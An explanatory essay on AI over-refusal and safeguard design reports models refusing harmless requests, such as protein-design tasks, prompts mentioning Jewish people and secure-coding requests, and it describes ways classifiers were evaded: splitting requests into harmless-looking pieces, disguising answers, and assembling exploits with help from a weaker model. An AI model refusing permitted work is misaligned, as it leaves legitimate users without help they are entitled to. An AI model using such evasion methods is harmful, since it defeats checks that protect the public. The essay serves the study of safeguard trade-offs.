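XSTest was the first test devoted to over-refusal. It has 250 safe questions that look dangerous, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and 200 similar questions that are unsafe. Without the unsafe questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright and partly refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

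Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts, in 2024. They tested 32 models and found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues note in *RefusalBench* (2026).

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such pattern among 21 models that anyone can download. The correlation between refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones was −0.03, or practically zero. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and answered 0.3% of harmful ones unsafely. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, with 0.8% and 0.2%, and the Indian model Airavata did badly on both, with 40.7% and 11.7%. (The two AI judges that graded the answers agreed closely about refusals but much less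 about which answers were unsafe.)

Many of the wrong refusals involved prompts about identity. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and a related model rejected a message expressing pride in being Jewish. Content moderation systems make the same mistake when they flag harmless posts for containing the word "black".

In fields such as biology, a request can be risky even when it contains no alarming words. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 47 protein-design tasks and gave each one three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a fairly dangerous organism, and one from a toxin or an organism under the tightest controls. In May 2026, they ran each of the resulting 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives recall minus the false positive rate, counting refusal of the riskiest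 target as correct.

| Model | Refused, human protein | Refused, riskiest target | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 points |

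Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3 behaved in opposite ways, but neither distinguished much between safe and risky targets. Refusals of harmless tasks more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused 100% of the riskiest tasks, so on this test Anthropic's customers got more false positives and no extra protection.

The last column is not a safety ranking, though. Even the riskiest prompts described plausible research, so some of the refusals counted as correct would have blocked legitimate scientists. The test also left out disguised requests, some of which a stricter system may stop.

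The results also combine the model's own refusals with those of any classifier around it. When Weidener and colleagues tried different system prompts on five models, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts, all refusals from Anthropic's models came from a filter outside the model. Opus 4.7 may therefore have become stricter because Anthropic changed a classifier, not because it trained the model differently.

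### Does better protection mean more refusals?

The two correlations across models conflict, and neither can show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. Some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which hides any trade-off within each model. Before-and-after comparisons of the same model are more useful, and they mostly show that added protection also leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

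When Röttger and colleagues tested a small Mistral model, it refused fewer than 1% of safe questions but answered more unsafe ones than any other model they tested. Adding a protective system prompt made it answer fewer unsafe questions but raised its refusals of safe ones to 9.6%.

Safety training can make a model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares ways of training models that reason at length before they answer. One method, R2D, made them refuse far more harmful requests but also substantially more harmless ones. Another, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection. The paper's own method, which has the model make its safety decision before it starts to reason, did better than either, though it still caused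 noticeable over-refusal in some models.

These tests mostly use plain harmful requests, but attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Refusal training has worked poorly against them. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak attempts in 2025, and one of its leading models, with ordinary safety training, blocked only 14%. Refusal training can therefore inconvenience honest users while stopping few people who disguise harmful requests.

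### Safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI moved away from training its models either to comply fully or to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the old approach depended too much on how a request sounded. They twice asked an earlier model, o3, for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered the question that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one worded more suspiciously. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, someone who asks such a question may be preparing a fireworks display, doing a school project or building a bomb.

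The new method judges the answer instead. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of three responses: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then gives the model's own answers a reward of

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but scores 0.1 for helpfulness, so it also earns 0.1. A general overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6. Training therefore favours the overview.

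OpenAI also changed its rule about wrongdoing. Models used to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions. Under the new rule, they should refuse if the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but may not coach a thief.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with each approach, and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new approach was safer on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and about as safe on the rest. It was slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts. Helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered safe alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

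The difference was larger between OpenAI's actual products, though they differ in other ways too. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy agreed with the overall result. They compared the two specially trained models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other's. They rated the new model more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. Because these reviewers used their own judgement, the improvement did not come only from OpenAI loosening its rule.

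A model can give a partial answer when its suspicion is too weak to justify a refusal, just as a system can require an extra check instead of blocking. This still leaves some honest users worse off. When Yuan and colleagues put the innocent-sounding pyrotechnics question to GPT-5, it withheld the figures that o3 had supplied and recommended official standards and the manufacturer's data, which would not help a licensed professional who needed those figures. OpenAI's helpfulness scores don't capture this harm because they cover only answers judged safe. If o3 gave a professional a complete answer that was graded unsafe, that answer would not count in o3's favour.

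### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic now relies more on separate classifiers to resist jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules classify producing restricted chemicals as harmful, and school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking as harmless.

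They then use an AI model without safety training to write requests and answers for every category on both lists. Software translates and rewords these examples and disguises some in the style of known jailbreaks. They train the classifiers on the resulting examples and on harmless material from contractors. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

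The harmless list improved security as well as convenience. Without the examples generated from it, the classifiers stopped far fewer attacks at the same false positive rate. A classifier that cannot recognise harmless chemistry gives it high scores, so the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking ordinary users, and more attacks get through.

One classifier screens the request before the model answers. A second scores the answer after each token (a word or part of a word) and stops it if the score passes a threshold. To set the two classifiers' thresholds, Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false positives to accept. On one set of real conversations, for example, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate. They then chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Persona's fraud team sets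 thresholds in much the same way.

An early prototype was very hard to jailbreak but refused too many requests to be usable. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

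Sharma and colleagues then expanded the harmless list, added training data and reset the thresholds. This cut the false positive rate on the same subject matter to about 1.7%. The new version also stopped more of the testers' attacks, though the testers had written them to beat the prototype. Much of the original 44% therefore came from a poor classifier and badly set thresholds, and was not necessary for security.

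In the main 2025 results, a version that covers only chemical weapons reduced the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by 23.7%.

Human attackers did better against Anthropic's classifiers than the generated attacks did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge in February 2025, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. It held for five days before four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had an unrealistic advantage because an automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

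The classifiers increased refusals more for chemists than for the average user. In a sample of 1,000 conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, which is about nine times the increase for ordinary traffic. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the false positive rate was 26%. Larger classifiers produced fewer false positives while stopping the same share of attacks, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

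### What the 0.38% figure measures

Anthropic has described the 0.38% figure in two ways. Sharma and colleagues report it as an increase in refusals. They compared refusals with and without the classifiers across 5,000 conversations and found a difference of about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted at the time that the increase was not statistically significant.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the next version of the system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call 0.38% the first version's "refusal rate" and compare it with 0.05% for the new one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop.

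The original description is correct, and the two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.38% counts only extra refusals, while the 0.05% counts everything the new classifiers flagged, including requests the model would have refused anyway, which makes the new system look worse than it is. But the 0.38% is a share of conversations and the 0.05% is a share of queries, which makes the new system look better. At ten queries per conversation, 0.05% of queries could mean about 0.5% of conversations. The first system also screened only for chemical weapons, while the new one covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well.

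For a fairer comparison, Cunningham and colleagues built a version of the old design that covers the same subjects as the new one. It refused 0.073% of real traffic. The new design's rate of 0.05% is about 32% lower, a much smaller improvement than 87%.

### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model reassemble them, or they could have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier did not flag it. In both cases, the evidence was spread across the request and the answer, and each classifier checked only one of them.

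Such disguises make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of these attacks on a model answering difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker without scientific training would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that people could find others that reduce accuracy less.

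The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, less than half the rate. A weakness counted as serious if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The exchange classifier also refused 0.038% of ordinary traffic, down from 0.073%. Both error rates fell because the classifier had more evidence, much as they do when a bank learns the age of an account. But it needed 50% more computing than the old classifiers.

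### Screening in two stages

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues had a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Their first version used a small model that needed about a third as much compute as the stronger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages used about 43% of the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on everything (33% for the first stage plus 10% for the second).

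The small model accounts for more than three quarters of that, so the next step was to replace it with a linear probe. The probe uses activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. It multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. This takes very little extra computation because the main model already produces the activations as it writes an answer. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

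A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average its score over several tokens, so one alarming word is not enough to trigger it. They also train it with a heavy penalty for confidently scoring a harmless exchange as harmful. At the same false positive rate, the probe stopped attacks nearly as well as the stronger classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

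The final system uses the probe as the first stage. For suspicious exchanges, it combines the scores of the probe and the stronger classifier, giving them roughly equal weight. Anthropic ran it on real traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model for a month from December 1, 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which the system records what it would have blocked. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

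Out of a million requests, the probe would pass 55,000 to the second stage, which would refuse 500 and clear the other 54,500. If Anthropic blocked everything the probe flagged, it would refuse 110 times as many requests. Legitimate users don't notice the second stage, whereas a bank's second check makes the customer find their phone and enter a code.

Running the stronger classifier on 5.5% of traffic takes about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run it on everything. Cunningham and colleagues report that compute fell about 40-fold in total compared with the exchange classifier, and most of the remaining reduction probably comes from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. Anthropic says the safeguards now add about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, down from 23.7% in 2025.

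A two-stage system lets a harmful exchange through if either stage misses it. If the probe flags 99% of attacks and the second stage catches 96% of those, the system catches about 95%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise the total above 99%. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, which is practical only because a false alarm at that stage uses a little computing and does not block anyone.

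In return, the second stage can refuse more readily. To keep refusals at 0.05% of all traffic, a single classifier can flag only one request in 2,000, while the second stage can flag about one in 110 of those it receives. If the two stages made unrelated mistakes, the second could use a much lower threshold and catch more attacks without increasing refusals overall. If they made identical mistakes, the first-stage probe would pass on exactly the harmless requests that the second stage wrongly flags, and there would be no gain. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores overlapped less with the stronger classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores overlapped with each other, so some of this gain is probably real.

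| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then stronger one | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses the least compute and has the lowest rate of weaknesses, but it refused more traffic than the two before it. The systems guarded different models at different times, so the increase may not mean much. If it is real, Anthropic accepted about 140 more refusals per million requests for a system that uses much less compute and may also be harder to break.

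The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. If it had been as weak as the 2025 design, they would have expected to find about four serious weaknesses, but even if every attempt were equally skilled, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

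### Who gets the 0.05%

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals probably affect legitimate users. Suppose 10 of every million requests are real attempts to get help with such weapons, and the system catches all of them. It refuses 500 requests, so 490 are false positives and the precision is 2%. By the cost rule, these refusals are worthwhile if missing one attempt is more than 49 times as bad as refusing a legitimate request, which is easy to believe of a weapon that could kill thousands.

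The refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If protein design makes up 0.1% of traffic and a system refuses a third of those requests, those refusals add only 0.033 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. A company could report a rate of 0.05% while refusing a third of protein designers' requests. Weidener and colleagues found a refusal rate of about a third for harmless protein-design tasks in three of the four Anthropic models they tested, though not in the model that produced the 0.05% figure.

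The overall rate also depends on where the operator sets the threshold, and a month of traffic to one model is weak evidence of the rate for the next model. Anthropic chose a far wider safety margin for Fable 5.

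## The safety margin on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers passed nearly all biology questions and much security work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company has since tightened the classifiers once and loosened them three times, usually publishing figures, which makes Fable the best documented case of the trade-off between robustness and false positives on an AI model.

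| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect on legitimate users | Reported evidence on misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 | Launch with a wide filter | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty |
| July 1 | New security classifier | More harmless coding flagged (no figure) | Over 99% of one technique blocked |
| August 7 | Revised biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" triggers on risky research (no figure) |
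| September 1 | Version 5.1 | About 60% fewer security interventions | Several tests, with results similar to Fable 5's |
| November 9 | Version 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | Safeguards said to be as robust as before |

The 5% isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers flagged, because the 5% is a share of sessions, each of which can contain many queries. Fable 5's classifiers also cover much more: security, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train a rival).

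Fallbacks are also spread unevenly across users, which the average doesn't show. At launch, the older model would have answered almost all of a biologist's requests and almost none of a novelist's.

### Four kinds of security request

In July, Anthropic explained how it sorts security requests. A vulnerability is a flaw an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
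| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
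| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 search for vulnerabilities that widely available models can already find, because this helps defenders more than attackers, but not for those that only top experts could spot. A classifier can hardly apply this rule precisely, since a request to check code for security holes reads the same whether the hole is obvious or nobody has ever noticed it. A safety margin is a crude way to handle such requests.

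The margin also protects against disguised requests, as the lower threshold did in the earlier worked example. If a jailbreak makes a harmful request look slightly safer, the request is still blocked. A jailbreak that gets a borderline request through gives the attacker only something that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic argued at the end of June that all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were of this minor kind.

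### A wide filter or a later launch

Anthropic's main defence of the wide filter, which it gave in August, is that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The blogger thezvi accepts this argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, because nobody had to use Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 was still available on the same terms. He reasons that if Anthropic had waited, users would have had Opus in every session instead of 5% of them. But he also wants Anthropic to reduce that share to 1% and then 0.1%.

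Falling back to an older model instead of refusing strengthens the argument. In the cost rule, C_FP becomes how much worse the older model's answer is than Fable's, and C_FN becomes the extra harm an attacker could do with Fable rather than the older model. A student who asks how vaccines work loses almost nothing, because both models can explain it. The loss is greatest on hard problems, so it falls mostly on professional biologists and security researchers.

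However, the comparison with a later launch only justifies releasing the model with some wide filter and doesn't show how wide it should be. Once Fable 5 was out, Anthropic was choosing between this margin and a slightly narrower one. To choose, it needed to know how many harmful requests the outer edge of the margin catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. Anthropic's announcements of Fable 5 and 5.1 don't give these figures.

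### Complaints and distorted tests

Users soon filed bug reports, some of which *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists by title. One complained of blocks on harmless messages. Another said that Fable 5 would not help edit a résumé for a job as an application security architect, and a third asked Anthropic to allow work on management software for laboratories that do no research. (The article's own title is misleading, since the 5% covers sessions with any fallback, not sessions in which Fable 5 blocked a greeting.)

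Matt Suiche, a security specialist at the start-up Tolmo, told TechCrunch that asking for "secure code" could trigger a fallback, and that the filter seemed to react to keywords. Anthropic lists secure coding as benign. If Suiche is right, some of these blocks resemble the trained refusals that Röttger and colleagues attributed to particular words.

The filter also made Fable 5 hard for outsiders to measure. When the model returned in July after a suspension, many users thought that Anthropic had made it worse. An outside benchmarking group took a day to find the reason, according to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a developer's blog. The model was the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it informs users of these fallbacks, but anyone who looked only at the final scores was judging a mixture of two models. (Anthropic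 withdrew a separate, hidden safeguard in June.)

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later compared Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. According to paddo, Fable lost these points to security safeguards on tasks unrelated to security.

Chance may explain part of the gap. If it doesn't, the safeguards must have intervened in at least 5% of the tasks, because each intervention can turn at most one success into a failure. The share was probably higher, since Opus 4.8 presumably solved some of the tasks it took over. If it solved half as many of them as Mythos would have, the safeguards intervened in about 17% of tasks. Difficult command-line tasks like these probably trigger the safeguards more often than ordinary use does.

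### The export-control order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This also blocked every American customer, and those blocks were false positives.

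Anthropic then tested whether the bypass had exposed abilities that other models lacked. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, working with the government and Amazon. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

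The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure Poireault (2026) also highlighted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. But that protection may not extend to other techniques, a problem Lunghi and colleagues warned about in fraud detection. Anthropic didn't say how much more often the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging.

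By Anthropic's own account, then, programmers got more false positives so that Fable 5 would stop doing something that attackers could get from weaker models. Under the cost rule, this makes little sense if C_FN covers only the direct harm from a miss, but much more if it also includes having to withdraw the product for nearly three weeks. UK banks became stricter when they had to refund fraud victims, and Anthropic faced a similar imbalance because a government could suspend Fable 5 over a miss but wouldn't do so over an interrupted debugging session.

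The government had some reason to be strict, because a bypass that exposes routine work may lead to one that exposes more, and Anthropic had an interest in calling this one minor. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The episode also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The rating depends on how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

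Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, a miss by Fable's classifier adds less harm as other companies' models catch up, so Anthropic should be able to narrow the safety margin even if the classifier never improves.

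### Looser filters from August to November

For the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules, describing in detail which harmless uses to allow. It asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on the new rules. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

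This change mainly narrowed the rule. At launch, the classifier only had to recognise biology, but now it had to distinguish between kinds of biology. That is harder, so Anthropic also needed a better classifier. About 85% of biology fallbacks disappeared in Anthropic's tests. Most of them must have come from questions that the company was willing to answer two months later.

Narrowing the rule also makes harmful requests easier to disguise. When Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology, an attacker had to make a request look unrelated to biology. Now making it look like a medical question may be enough. Anthropic points out how similar good and bad purposes can look. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to prevent.

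The changes in version 5.1 are less clear. Anthropic says in one place that its security safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives" and in another that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because interventions also include correct blocks. Anthropic adds that part of the drop came from a change in the rules, which now let Fable look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them.

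Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times, including 30 times to stop people from looking for vulnerabilities, and the new one intervened 40 times, never for that reason. Interventions of other kinds would then have fallen from 70 to 40, or by 43%. Anthropic doesn't give the actual breakdown.

Anthropic does offer evidence that the classifier improved too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a test on purely defensive work, such as fixing known flaws and responding to break-ins. Anthropic's rules treated this work as benign both before and after the change, yet Fable 5.1 blocked much less of it than Fable 5 did. A higher blocking threshold could have had the same effect, but Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. It doesn't make clear whether the margin is wider than Fable 5's or only wider than that of Opus 5, whose safeguards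 still trigger less often.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1, including about 60% fewer in security and 40% fewer in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If nearly all blocked requests were in these two categories, security made up roughly three quarters of the requests 5.1 blocked.

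Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, as 5.1 did, so the fall probably came more from a better classifier or a higher threshold than from a narrower rule. Organisations that need help with such work can apply to one of Anthropic's verification programmes.

Combined, the reported reductions would leave about 16 security blocks for every 100 made before version 5.1, and about 9 biology blocks for every 100 made at launch. These totals are rough because Anthropic measured the changes at different times and on different mixes of products. The security baseline also included the stricter July classifier, so security blocks may have fallen by less since the original launch.

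### Did more harmful requests get through?

Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the filter still stops what it should. Anthropic gave no catch rate for the August biology revision. It said only that it had checked that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. For version 5.1, it published several tests of the security safeguards.

The 5.1 classifiers scored almost perfectly on plainly harmful security requests. But scores that high can't show small differences, and real attackers disguise their requests. Anthropic therefore also used an AI attacker that could call the model 400 times, see which requests the safeguards blocked, and go back to try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

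Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. In ten sessions, the testers split the job into permitted requests that looked defensive or educational, and never told Fable what the target was. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but all four needed help from a weaker model, which assembled the pieces in three of them.

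Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well unaided, so these exploits may add little danger. But they show a disadvantage of a narrower filter, since someone can use the harmless requests it allows to collect the parts of an exploit. A wider margin would probably have blocked some of those requests.

The fallback model may also be easier to attack, and legitimate users get it when the filter wrongly flags their requests. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model.

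The classifiers matter more because the model itself seldom refuses. Its trained refusals caused almost no false positives in a test covering 16 policy areas. Without the classifiers or a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects and responded safely to 94.7% of the harmful ones, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. On Claude.ai, where the system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.5% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones.

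Anthropic can also look for misuse after the model has answered, when a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation straight after responding. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

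Since misuse is rare, most flagged conversations would still be harmless. Such a system would be a poor basis for blocking people, but it can help reviewers decide what to read first.

Zhang and colleagues say that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Fable 5 launched that same month with Anthropic's widest safety margin yet. The misuse may have involved other models, or subjects such as fraud that the blocking classifiers don't cover. A wide margin in biology and security doesn't rule out misuse elsewhere.

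### GPT-6 Astra and competition

OpenAI also accepted some false positives. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, and it later adjusted them.

A safeguard that stops work can do more harm than one that falls back to another model. Suppose an AI agent is halfway through a job of 1,000 requests when a classifier wrongly flags one. With a fallback, an older model can carry on, perhaps less well. If the system stops, someone has to notice and restart the job, which could take hours if the agent was running overnight. Slowing the agent down may do little harm when nobody is waiting for the results, but much more when a security team is using it to respond to a break-in.

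Customers who read a warning know to expect false positives, but not how many. Even a published block rate would be hard to compare with Anthropic's "under 5% of sessions", because the two companies' users give the models different work. A customer choosing between Fable and Astra would do better to run the same jobs on both and count how many each model finishes correctly and how often the safeguards intervene.

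Competition gives both companies a reason to reduce false positives. The entrepreneur Joseph Perla said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. A programmer can switch models in an afternoon, whereas Californians waiting for unemployment benefits could not take their claims to another agency. Competition does much less to protect the people harmed by a miss, because they are usually not customers.

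## Secret rules and exemptions for trusted users

Fable's users can see when a security or biology classifier intervenes, so an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. A visible filter therefore has to block a wider range of requests. An operator may be able to use a narrower filter if it hides its decisions, or it can keep the wide filter and exempt users it has reason to trust.

### Hiding the decision

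*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) explains how secrecy helped Facebook against spammers and phishers. It divides an attack into four phases. In the first, Facebook hasn't noticed the attack. In the second, Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response. In the third, the response works and the attacker hasn't realised. In the fourth, the attacker realises and looks for a way round it. Facebook wants the first two phases to be short and the last two long.

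Hiding the response lengthens the third phase. For example, suspected phishers can still see the messages they have sent, but their targets can't, so the phishers have no reason to change their wording.

In the earlier example, attackers learned to lower their scores, and the operator had to double its false positive rate to catch them all. If secrecy prevents nine in ten attackers from learning what to change, the operator can keep its threshold at 60 and miss 2.5% of attackers instead of 25%. Few operators would then lower the threshold to 50, because that would flag about 5,700 more legitimate users for each extra attacker caught, ten times as many as without secrecy.

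Secrecy may also reduce rushed decisions. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. On those figures, using the less accurate classifier today produces 20 mistakes, compared with 1,000 from waiting for the better one. If attackers take weeks to notice a defence, Facebook has fewer new attacks to respond to quickly and more time to build accurate classifiers.

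However, a mistaken block is worse for the person affected when they aren't told about it. If Facebook wrongly hides someone's message without telling them, they think it was delivered and may conclude that their friend is ignoring them. If they knew about the block, they could phone the friend instead.

### Delayed bans

Some makers of online games delay bans for a similar reason. People who sell cheating programs test them. If a game bans players minutes after they switch on a new version, the seller knows that the company can detect it, and can make small changes until the bans stop. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, therefore delays many of its bans, and other companies ban thousands of players at once. By then a cheating player may have used several versions, and the seller can't easily tell which one the company detected.

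Delaying bans gives a game company time to check its evidence, but honest players keep losing to cheats in the meantime. If the company bans cheats every four weeks, each one keeps playing for an average of two weeks after being detected. That may be acceptable in a game, but a bank could hardly let a thief empty accounts for two weeks to hide how it had detected the theft.

Secret evidence also makes mistakes hard to challenge. Valve doesn't tell banned players what its anti-cheat software detected, so an innocent player can do little except deny cheating, as many guilty players also do. In 2010, Valve wrongly banned about 12,000 players of a Call of Duty game, then lifted the bans, apologised and gave the players free copies of another game.

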